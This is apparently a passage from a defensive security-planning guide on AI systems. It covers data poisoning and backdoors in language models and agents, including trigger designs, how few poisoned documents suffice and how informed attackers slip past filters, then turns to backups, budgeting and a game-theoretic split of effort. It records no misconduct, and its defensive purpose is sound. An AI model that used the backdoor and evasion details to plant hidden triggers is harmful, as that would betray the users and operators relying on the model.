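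| Plant a backdoor | The model approves any claim that contains a certain phrase | Not unless the phrase is in the test | Provenance records, filtering, backdoor testing, limits on what the model can do |
| Shift what the model says on a subject | A clinic fills the web with praise for a doubtful treatment | Only if the test covers that treatment | Choice of sources, agreement between independent sources, regular questions on sensitive subjects |
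| Destroy or lock data | A gang encrypts the claim files and demands money | Nobody needs a test | Offline backups, rehearsed recovery, few accounts that can delete |

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models cope extremely well with random errors in their training labels, so degrading one is harder than it sounds. A small model trained on a few thousand claim files has less protection. Attacks that don't reduce a model's accuracy are more worrying than those that do.

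### Getting bad data into a public dataset

Much of the earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could gain that ability.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

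To see what this could do, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of the dataset with 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) replaced. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Researchers bought some expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this, and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. The search is several years old and covered a single method, so it's weak evidence about what attackers do now.

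Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers usually train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which can preserve a bad edit after it has been undone. Wikipedia took these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program read the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page, and edit the page just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

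### How little poison a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of all training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text to reach even 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half learned from about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the other half, all in the two smallest sizes, learned from about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce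 nonsense after the trigger.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

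The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of a model's 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough for a success rate above 90%. Fine-tuning is the more urgent worry for the claims company because its labelling supplier could insert 90 poisoned examples without anyone having to post anything on the web.

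These results cast doubt on one piece of official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that outnumbering the poison hardly helps, but that further training on clean data alone, after the model had trained on the poison, slowly weakened a backdoor.

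A backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

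One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. The table shows how often the finished agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
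|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate on a single attempt is lower. For the largest model with the file path trigger, it could be as low as 8% and still produce a 92.7% chance of at least one success over 32 attempts. Even a rate that low would be a concern for a company whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day.

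Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in 250 of Souly's documents. When they cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. The trend with size is alarming, but leading models have far more than four billion weights, and nobody has shown how far it continues.

### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the model's architecture. Suppose the start-up downloads the design for an image recognition model from an unofficial website. Someone has added a small branch to the design that checks each picture for a yellow square in one corner. The branch adds zero to the result unless the square is present, in which case it adds a number large enough to force the answer "civilian vehicle".

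This kind of backdoor may survive retraining. Even if the start-up discarded all the weights and trained again on perfect data, the branch would still be there because training didn't create it. Checking the training data wouldn't reveal it. An engineer can look for it by comparing the design with the original publisher's signed version and asking about any part that training never changes. Sherman recommends that government agencies ask vendors of finished models how they tested for both kinds of backdoor.

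### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Tests on ordinary inputs miss backdoors because the attacker designs the model to behave well on those inputs. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on general tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

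A larger test wouldn't help much. If the trigger appears in one claim in 100,000, a test of 5,000 randomly chosen claims has about a 5% chance of including it. Even then, the company would see one odd answer in 5,000 and probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

### Shifting what a model says

Someone who wants to change what models say about a subject can do so without a trigger by putting the message in training data or on pages that a chatbot searches when it answers a question. A page can influence answers as soon as it is online, but that influence can stop when the page disappears. Changes to training data take months to have an effect, which lasts until the developer trains the model again.

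Wikipedia is an obvious target for data poisoning because so many models learn from it. Fine-tuning data may be easier to exploit. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and others in which about 100 poisoned examples made an older model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

This kind of influence is easy to overestimate. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it from a propaganda site or from a newspaper that quoted the site, or it may have made the claim up. Anyone who suspects that a government is steering a chatbot through its websites should ask the same questions with web search on and off, and check which pages the answers cite. A question that repeats the propaganda's phrases is more likely to bring up its pages than one an ordinary person would ask.

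A model's answers are probably easiest to influence on subjects that few people write about. The clinic with the doubtful treatment would struggle to change what a model says about aspirin, but its own pages might be almost everything the web has on its treatment. NSA and its partners advise developers who use web data to look for agreement between sites, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many of them. The claims company could more simply take medical facts from a short list of sources chosen in advance.

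### Recording, signing and approving changes

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. NSA and its partners recommend keeping it in a signed ledger that people can add to but can't edit. They also want whoever changes a dataset to sign the new version.

At the claims company, a program might record the sender, time and hash of each batch of labelled files from the supplier before anyone opens it. An engineer would then correct some dates, save the result as version 42 and sign it, and a colleague would review the changes and add a second signature. The training program would check both signatures and would not start if either was missing or the files no longer matched the signed version. The joint guidance likewise recommends aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check, then auditing the whole database.

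The person who edits the data shouldn't be able to approve it, and neither the editor nor the approver should be able to alter the ledger. Otherwise, one disloyal engineer or an attacker with one stolen account could change the data and hide the change.

An approver who reads only a sample of the data may still miss the poisoned examples. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 24,500 examples, as in the study of refusals, and 90 are poisoned. Reading 200 at random gives the approver about a 52% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 800, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned example when they saw it.

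Signatures show who vouched for data, but not whether the data is true. They are mainly useful once something has gone wrong. If the company learns that a supplier's employee was taking bribes in May, it can use the ledger to find which files to remove and which models to retrain. The joint guidance also suggests asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier that barely checked could truthfully sign this, so the company should also ask how the supplier checked.

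### Filtering out poison

Filters look for training examples that seem out of place. Many of them convert each example into a list of numbers, group similar examples, and remove the groups or single examples that don't fit.

A filter can remove nearly all the poisoned data and may still leave enough to help an attack succeed. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. But when it removed 99% of the poison, 54 poisoned examples remained, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

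Defences did worse in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which tested six of them on programs that learn to recognise malicious software. With labels from Microsoft Defender, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time without a defence and 89% to 93% with one. The best result against any single detector came from training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers, but the attack still succeeded 77% of the time. NSA and its partners recommend combining models in this way, and it may help more against cruder attacks.

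Poisoned examples with correct labels are especially hard to find. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, they look statistically normal and get past standard detectors. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that examine only the data. In some of its tests, the defender knew the attack's exact method and target.

Filters also remove clean data, and *SAGE* (2026) notes that many methods discard large amounts of it to catch poisoned data. For the claims company, the examples that look out of place will include rare injuries, the cases where its model most needs training examples.

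Filtering is still worth doing because it forces the attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If 250 have to get through and the filter catches 98% of them, the attacker has to plant about 12,500, which takes more work and is much more likely to attract attention. This estimate assumes that the filter catches every kind of poisoned document equally well, but a careful attacker will try to write ones that it catches less often.

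### Testing for backdoors

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to look for its effects. One method is to change an input repeatedly, for example by laying other pictures over a photograph. The answer from a model that hasn't been tampered with should vary as the photograph becomes harder to see. If the answer stays the same, a trigger may be controlling it. This method works best when the trigger is a visible mark, and would probably be little help when the trigger is an ordinary-looking file path.

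The tester can also use the register's list of who might want a backdoor, and why, to guess what would trigger it. The claims company could try the names of clinics, law firms and towns that a fraud ring might use, and see whether changing only the name changes the decision. A supplier of military software would test different triggers because it faces different attackers.

Because any of these tests can fail, the company should also limit what a triggered model could do. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted makes an agent fetch a program from the attacker's server. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses can't fetch it, whatever the trigger is. If the claims company has a person review every payment above a certain amount, an attacker who uses a backdoor to get claims approved can steal only small sums at a time.

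### Attackers who know the defences

Most of these defences are public, and a capable attacker will have read about them.

| Defence | What an informed attacker can do | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes from the dataset's maker | Corrupt the page before the maker visits it | Checks on the content itself |
| Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture | Adjust the harmful picture until its hash matches | Exact hashes |
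| Holding back a Wikipedia snapshot so that volunteers can undo bad edits | Choose articles that few people watch, or make subtle edits that look valid | Approval by trusted moderators |
| Trusting only what many sites agree on | Put the same material on many sites | Counting separate owners instead of pages |
| Filters that compare new data with a trusted clean sample | Get a few bad examples into the sample | A sample from records that outsiders never touched |
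| Filters that look for scripted conversations | State the harmful rule in ordinary prose | Reading samples, limits on what the model can do |
| Watching for sudden changes in a model's performance | Add poison slowly, or plant a backdoor that leaves performance alone | Comparison with an older signed version |

There is evidence for several of these failures. SAGE cites earlier tests of five filters that rely on a clean sample. All five failed when less than 1% of the sample was bad, and for one of them, one bad image in 100 was enough. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary documents, such as software notes that state the rule, generally worked better than scripted conversations. Such documents also have no telltale format for filters to detect.

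The last row also comes from the joint guidance, in which NSA and its partners say that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changes in the world, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. That is a reasonable first guess if the attacker is careless, but a patient attacker can exploit it by degrading the model gradually.

Some attackers don't need to know which defence they face. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studied models that predict a number, as the claims company's model might when it estimates the cost of an injury. The defences failed against an attacker who knew the model and its training data but not the defence, and who tried to keep the poisoned data inconspicuous.

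Exact hashes, offline copies and restrictions on what a model can do hold up better than filters, because they don't depend on recognising poisoned data. A planner who expects a skilled attacker should spend more on these and treat filters as a useful extra.

### A worked example with web images

Suppose the start-up wants to train on Conceptual Captions 3M, a public list of 3.3 million captioned pictures from 2018. An attacker has spent $1,000 on expired domains and now controls about 2,600 of the addresses. (This is roughly what Carlini and colleagues found that the money would buy.)

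The start-up downloads the pictures and compares their hashes with those of the originals. When Carlini and colleagues did this in 2023, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Websites had probably resized or compressed many of the other 1.8 million. The attacker's 2,600 pictures would be about one in 700 of the mismatches, so a mismatch on its own is almost no evidence of an attack.

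| Check | The attacker's pictures | Harmlessly changed pictures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Rejects them all | Rejects them all | Pictures that were already bad in 2018 |
| Perceptual hash | Rejects the careless ones | Keeps most | Pictures the attacker has adjusted to match |
| Date the domain last changed hands | Flags them all | Keeps most | Pictures on a hacked site that still has its old owner |
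| Comparison of picture and caption | Flags those that don't fit | Keeps most | A picture that fits its caption but contains a trigger |
| Accuracy test on ordinary photographs | Notices nothing | Notices nothing | Any backdoor |

If 1.1 million pictures are enough, the start-up should use only the pictures whose hashes match exactly. This completely stops anyone who bought a domain after 2018. The hashes are easy to get, because the makers of this dataset and five others began publishing them after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

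If the start-up needs more pictures than the exact matches, it can also keep some of the changed ones. It should drop those whose domains have new owners and compare the rest with their captions. The loss might be small. In 2022, about 1% of the pictures in this dataset were on expired domains, though that figure excludes domains that new owners had already bought. Ownership records also cause some false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have changed hands, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily.

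If copyright and privacy law allow it, the start-up should save and sign its own copy of the pictures it chooses. Next year's training run can then use that copy instead of downloading the pictures again, so domains that expire in the meantime won't affect it.

### Ransom and recovery

An extortion gang can stop an AI company from working without understanding AI. It breaks into the network, encrypts the files the company can't do without, and offers to sell the key. The company's own encryption doesn't prevent this, because the gang can encrypt files that are already encrypted. Some attackers destroy data without demanding money, as TeamPCP's wiper program did on the servers it targeted.

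The main defence is a backup the attacker can't reach. Gangs often look for backups before they announce themselves, so a backup that the ordinary administrator account can delete offers little protection. At least one copy should be offline or in storage that blocks all changes for a fixed period, even by administrators.

The claims company needs to copy its weights, along with the training files, labels, training code and exact settings it would need to rebuild the model. It also needs the keys to its encrypted backups. If the only copy of those keys was on a machine the gang has locked, the backups are useless.

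The age of the backups matters as much as their number. Suppose someone alters the training data in March and the company notices in June. If it keeps backups for only 30 days, every copy contains the alteration, so restoring one won't remove it. Keeping one signed copy from each month for a year would let the company restore the unaltered data from February.

A backup that nobody has ever restored might not work. In a rehearsal, the staff should start with empty machines, restore the data, check its signatures and run the model on a known set of claims to see whether the answers match. They should also time the rehearsal, so that the company knows how long recovery takes before customers are waiting for it. Copying ten terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than nine days. Restoring from a disk kept within driving distance would be much faster.

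Backups don't protect against a gang that has also copied the claim files and threatens to publish them. Paying the gang might bring back locked data, but the company can't confirm that the gang has deleted its own copy. To limit the harm from publication, the company has to have kept fewer files before the attack.

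## Choosing among protections on a limited budget

By the fifth step, the planner has a longer list of measures than the organisation can pay for. Most of them address a real entry in the register, so removing bad ideas won't shorten the list enough. A sensible order is to pay for baseline controls first, because they help against almost every actor, and then divide the remaining money according to the threat profiles.

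### Baseline controls

Baseline controls come first because they still help if the register is wrong. The claims company can stop 32 people from downloading weights they don't need, close the testing data folder to sales staff and scan its code for passwords. These steps might take a week, and they would hinder the departing engineer, the fraud ring, any gang that searches public code for passwords, and attackers the company never thought of.

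A planner who isn't sure whether a control belongs in the baseline can count the rows of the register where it would help. Multifactor authentication, prompt software updates and an offline backup help in most rows. A forensic watermark in the weights helps in only one or two, so the planner has to weigh it against other controls for the money left after the baseline.

The baseline also has to be small enough for the staff to run. *Cyber Prep 2.0* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017) describes organisations that buy security products and then abandon them because they have too few people, or too little expertise, to use them. It recommends that each organisation choose goals that suit its size, culture, legal duties and the threats that concern it most, and contrasts this with all-or-nothing compliance schemes. A research group with no security programme could start with the measures RAND lists for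 SL1 and add to them as it hires people.

### NIST's unfinished guides for AI

NIST is writing two guides that should eventually help organisations choose a baseline for AI systems. Neither is finished.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of 106 security outcomes, to AI. It gives outcomes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For example, knowing which parts of the business depend on AI gets a 1 for securing AI systems, a 2 for defence and a 3 for resisting attacks. Where AI raises no special issue, the draft's guidance is to apply standard practice.

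These priorities are a reasonable guide to what to do first, though Megas and colleagues say that setting them is subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. The priorities also stay the same whoever the attacker is. In 2017, Bodeau and Graubart made a similar complaint about the Cybersecurity Framework, which called for organisations to match their strategy to the threats they face but didn't explain how.

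NIST took comments on the profile until the end of January and held three working sessions in April and May. It planned to publish the next draft in 2026. In mid-November it was still reviewing comments, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The profile's new name follows a September 29 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

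The other guide is a series of control overlays that adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which best fits the claims company's model. The outline assumes an organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. It adds or adapts controls for AI, such as least privilege for models and data pipelines, measures against exfiltration, and provenance records.

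The overlay will match each control to the attack it addresses, using NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning. This should suit a planner who has already recorded what attackers want. A planner who expects poisoning, for example, could look up the controls for poisoning and ignore those for theft.

NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed nothing newer than the January outline. On November 9, NIST (2026) also released a new draft of the catalogue of attacks, which concentrates on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until December 18.

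NIST proposed the overlays as optional guidance, but such guidance often becomes harder to refuse. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on another NIST draft, notes that government contracts already require some earlier NIST publications. Companies hoping to sell to the US government should probably treat the overlays as a future requirement. Other organisations can start with the existing catalogue, since most of the controls in the outline come from it.

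### Six factors for ranking measures

Once the baseline is in place, the planner has to rank what is left. Sherman lists six factors that could affect the order:

- how likely the threat scenario is
- how serious its consequences would be
- the one-time cost of mitigating it
- the ongoing cost of mitigating it
- how fast the threat actor evolves and adapts
- how feasible it is to patch the vulnerabilities involved

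Most of these factors fit into simple arithmetic, though Sherman doesn't combine them into a formula. Likelihood multiplied by consequence gives the expected loss per year, and a measure is worth roughly the amount it lowers that loss.

How quickly attackers adapt affects the yearly cost of a protection, because it determines how long the protection stays useful. Suppose a filter for poisoned data costs $300,000 to build and $50,000 a year to run. It costs $110,000 a year if it works for five years, but $350,000 for a single year of protection if attackers learn to get past it within a year. Deleting data the organisation doesn't need remains effective even when attackers adapt.

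A planner can rule out an infeasible measure before doing any calculations. For example, a university with thousands of connected devices may not be able to secure them all, even if it spent all the money it could.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the organisation. A 2% chance of losing $10 million and a 50% chance of losing $400,000 both come to $200,000 a year, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank would survive only the smaller loss. Sherman accepts that some organisations will give priority to unlikely disasters and others to frequent, smaller losses. A start-up whose main asset is one model should probably give priority to disasters, and it may reasonably pay more for a protection than expected loss alone would justify.

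### Sherman's two plans

Sherman applies the method to the university and the start-up, and chooses different protections for each.

| | University | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Industrial espionage firm | Chinese military hacker |
| Data component | Health data for training AI models | Weights of an image recognition model |
| Intent | Money | Probably to steal the technology |
| Capability | Very good at breaking into routers, mobile phones and other devices at the edge of a network, but can't decrypt large datasets | Very good at breaking into networks and decrypting data |
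| Vulnerability | Too many connected devices to secure | Strong logins, but many vendors and contractors |
| Consequence | A high-impact theft of the data | A competitor reaches the market first, and the start-up may go out of business |
| Protections | Encryption, isolated keys, offline storage whenever possible | Partitioned systems, many false copies of the weights, offline storage for used training and testing data |

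The university's plan relies mainly on encryption, but the start-up's relies more on hiding and separating files because its attacker may be able to decrypt what they steal.

Both plans look sensible, but Sherman doesn't calculate what the measures would achieve. A planner can use rough numbers to check whether the measures are worth the money.

### Testing the university's plan

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance each year that the espionage firm tries to steal the health data, a 0.5 chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of $8 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $8 million, or $1.2 million a year.

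The university is choosing between encryption with key isolation and a programme to secure its network devices. Encryption cuts the firm's chance of success to 0.1, because the firm can usually steal only unreadable files. Securing the devices cuts it to 0.3, because the staff will miss some of them.

| Protection | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss | Expected loss if the firm can get a researcher's login |
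|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Encryption with key isolation | 0.1 | $0.24 million | $0.96 million |
| Secured network devices | 0.3 | $0.72 million | $0.72 million |

Encryption is clearly better in the third column, but securing the devices is better in the last. There, a researcher's login gives the firm a readable copy despite the encryption, which leaves the firm's chance of success at 0.4. Securing the devices helps as much as before, because the university's storage accepts logins only from its own network, so the firm still has to get through a device first.

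This worry is realistic because Sherman's espionage firm is good at breaking into mobile phones, and a researcher's phone is likely to contain a login. Even if the firm can't decrypt large datasets, as assumed, that may not matter much if it can steal a login.

The planner may not know whether the firm can get a login. If the probability that it can is q, the expected loss with encryption is 0.24 + 0.72q million dollars. This equals the expected loss with secured devices, $0.72 million, when q is two-thirds. Encryption is therefore the better choice unless the planner thinks the firm has more than a two-thirds chance of getting a login.

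Offline storage makes Sherman's full plan stronger than encryption alone. Suppose the university can keep half of the records offline, and this halves the loss to $4 million. Even if the firm gets a login, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × $4 million, or $0.48 million, which is lower than the expected loss from securing the devices. Hardware keys for the researchers' logins would probably help too, and they are cheap enough to include in the baseline.

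The two least certain numbers, the chance of an attempt and the size of the loss, don't affect the choice between encryption and secured devices. Both options' expected losses are multiplied by the same two numbers, so if the chance of an attempt were 0.1 instead of 0.3, every expected loss would fall by two-thirds and the order would stay the same. The two numbers do affect whether a measure is worth its price. If securing the devices costs $600,000 a year and saves $480,000, the university shouldn't do it. If the chance of an attempt is 0.5, securing them saves $800,000 and is worth the money.

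### Testing the start-up's plan

Sherman says the start-up's measures are meant to protect its model weights as well as possible. Only some of them do that.

Partitioning the network protects the weights directly. If the contractor who maintains the training software works in a separate part, a hacker who takes over the contractor's account still has to cross into the part that holds the weights. Partitioning also addresses the vulnerability that most worries the start-up, its many vendors and contractors.

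False copies of the weights are useful only if someone on the start-up's staff can respond to an alarm within minutes, at any hour. Suppose the start-up stores 20 false copies beside the real file. A thief who picks files at random has only a 1 in 21 chance of opening the real one before setting off an alarm. But if each file takes up 100 megabytes, the thief can copy all 21 in 28 minutes at 10 megabits a second and find the real one later by testing them on a few photographs. Keeping someone on call to respond in time would cost far more than making the false copies.

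Moving old training and testing data offline protects that data but not the weights, which stay on the network. The testing data would help someone who wants to fool the model. If the start-up thinks there is a 40% chance that the hacker wants to do this, as in the earlier threat profile, offline storage might still be worth paying for. The plan should list offline storage beside that aim, so that nobody counts it as protection against the theft of weights.

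The plan also omits the cheap measures in the map of attack paths, such as deleting the old copy of the weights. The start-up should take all of these measures before it makes any false copies.

Encryption can still help against a hacker skilled at decryption. Attackers who read encrypted files have usually found the key or a mistake in how the software uses it, since breaking a good modern cipher is much harder. Isolating the keys is therefore still useful. A revised plan would start with the cheap measures and isolated keys, then add partitioning, and leave the false copies until the start-up can pay someone to monitor them.

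### When attackers respond to the defences

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same when the defences change. That may be roughly true of accidents, such as an engineer carelessly posting a password in public code, because they aren't planned around the company's security. It can be badly wrong for an attacker who looks for the easiest way in.

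The claims company keeps its claim files on its own servers, and its labelling supplier has copies. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a gang attacks the supplier this year, and a 0.2 chance that such an attack succeeds. For the company, the chances are 0.1 and 0.15. Either theft would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $300,000 at the supplier and $75,000 at the company, or $375,000 in total.

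The company pays for a thorough audit of the supplier's software, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.05. According to the formula, the total falls to $150,000, a saving of $225,000. But if the gang notices that the supplier has become a difficult target, it may direct all its attempts at the company. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 0.15 × $5 million, or $300,000, so the audit saves only $75,000.

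The university has the same problem. Encrypting its data gives the espionage firm a reason to try to steal a researcher's login, so the university has to account for its decision to encrypt when it estimates the chance of a stolen login.

How much this matters depends largely on the actor's targeting. A gang with no particular target will probably leave for an easier victim, so the formula may even understate the benefit of a visible defence. A persistent actor will look for another route. The formula is least reliable for actors with high targeting ratings, the same actors for whom threat profiles are most useful.

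An outsider may have to guess what the defences are, though companies reveal a lot about them in published security policies and job advertisements. An employee can usually see most of the defences, and an intruder who stays in a network for months will learn about them. It is safer to assume that malicious employees and long-term intruders will see the plan and respond to it.

### Splitting effort between weights and training data

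Defenders can use game theory to plan for attackers who respond to their protections. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before choosing. In the security version, the defender moves first by dividing its protection among several targets, and the attacker then picks the target that offers the most gain.

Suppose a company has one unit of effort to split between protecting its weights and its training data. If it puts a share c into the weights, an attack on the weights fails with probability c. The training data gets the remaining 1 − c, so an attack on the data succeeds with probability c. The game is zero-sum, so the company loses whatever the attacker gains.

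Suppose a thief values the weights at 10 and the training data at 4, and the company spends a share c of its budget on protecting the weights and the rest on the data. The thief can expect 10(1 − c) from attacking the weights and 4c from attacking the data, and will choose the larger. The company does best when the two are equal, because shifting money toward either asset would raise the thief's expected gain from attacking the other. Solving 10(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 10/14, or about 71%, and an expected loss of 2.86.

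A saboteur instead values the weights at 2 and the training data at 8. Solving 2(1 − c) = 8c gives c = 20% and an expected loss of 1.6.

| Share of effort on weights | Expected loss if the thief comes | Expected loss if the saboteur comes |
|---|---|---|
| 71%, the best plan against the thief | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 56%, a compromise | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 20%, the best plan against the saboteur | 8 | 1.6 |

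The table shows how much a company can lose by misreading an attacker's intent. A company that prepares for the thief and meets the saboteur loses 5.71, more than three times what it would have lost with the right plan. A company that makes the opposite mistake loses 8.

The compromise makes the thief's gain from the weights equal to the saboteur's gain from the data. Solving 10(1 − c) = 8c gives c = 10/18, or about 56%, which limits the loss to 4.44 whichever of them attacks.

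Even when the attacker's intent is uncertain, the compromise doesn't have the lowest average loss. If the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the attacker is the thief, preparing for the thief gives an average loss of 0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 5.71, or 4.0, compared with 4.44 for the compromise. In this game, preparing for the thief has the lowest average loss when the chance of facing the thief is above 44%, and preparing for the saboteur has the lowest when it is below. The compromise makes sense for a company that doesn't trust its 60% estimate or couldn't survive the larger loss if it prepared for the wrong attacker.

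The company can also use the game to estimate the value of better intelligence. If it knew which attacker was coming before it divided its effort, its average loss would be 0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 1.6, or about 2.35, instead of 4.0. The difference of 1.65 is the most that perfect information about intent is worth. Real evidence about intent is never perfect, so it is worth less, but it may still be a better use of the budget than more protection.

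Misjudging how much a thief values the weights matters much less than misjudging an actor's intent. If a planner estimates that value at 10 and it is actually 12, the best share of effort to spend on protecting the weights rises only from 71% to 75%. Planners should therefore spend more time working out whether an actor wants to steal or sabotage than estimating what the weights are worth.

### What the game says about baseline controls

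Some protections help with both targets, such as a secure login system that every attacker has to get past. Suppose the company could put a quarter of its effort into a shared protection that cuts every attack's chance of success by 30%. It would then have only three-quarters of its effort left to split between the targets, so the compromise would cap the loss at 5.56 instead of 4.44. The shared protection would reduce this by 30%, to 3.89, leaving the company better off. In this game, a protection this effective is worth adopting as long as it takes less than about 43% of the total effort.

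This is a fairly strong argument for baseline controls, because the company benefits without having to know who will attack. It also shows that a baseline can take too much effort. A company that spent half its effort on a shared protection this weak would do worse than one that had none.

The game leaves out a lot. Real protections can't be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, and the first week of work on a component usually achieves more than the tenth. The defender's loss may also not equal the attacker's gain. A thief might make $1 million from a start-up's weights while the start-up loses its whole business. The game therefore can't justify spending exactly 56% of a budget on anything, but a planner can use it to see how bad the result would be if the threat profile were wrong.

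### A budget for the claims company

Suppose the claims company has paid for its baseline and has $120,000 a year left. The figures below are invented. The gang's row includes attacks on both the supplier and the company.

| Measure | Threat actor | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people for any export of the weights | Departing engineer | $360,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
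| Delete old bank account numbers, including the supplier's copies | Extortion gang | $375,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 | $40,000 |
| Audit the supplier's software | Extortion gang | $375,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 | $100,000 |
| Return a decision through the API instead of an exact score | Rival software company | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Deletion is a safer choice than the audit, although the two appear to save the same amount. Deletion lowers the cost of a theft from $5 million to $2 million wherever the theft happens, so it still helps if the gang switches from attacking the supplier to attacking the company. The audit loses two-thirds of its benefit if the gang switches.

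If the company buys both measures, it saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Once a theft costs only $2 million, the audit saves at most $90,000, which is less than its price. If the gang switches targets, the audit saves $30,000. A planner who ranked the measures once and bought from the top of the list would miss this, so it's better to recalculate the savings after each choice.

The company can afford the other three measures, which together cost exactly $120,000. It gives up the audit and accepts that the supplier's software may have flaws nobody has looked for. It can still ask the supplier for a list of the free libraries the software uses, and require that list in the next contract.

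## Testing the plan and revising it as adversaries change

By the sixth step, the planner has a list of controls, each with the strongest class of attacker it should stop. Most of these entries are still predictions. The planner can test some of them before a real attack, and the rest need a review date.

### Exercises held to one actor's means and goal

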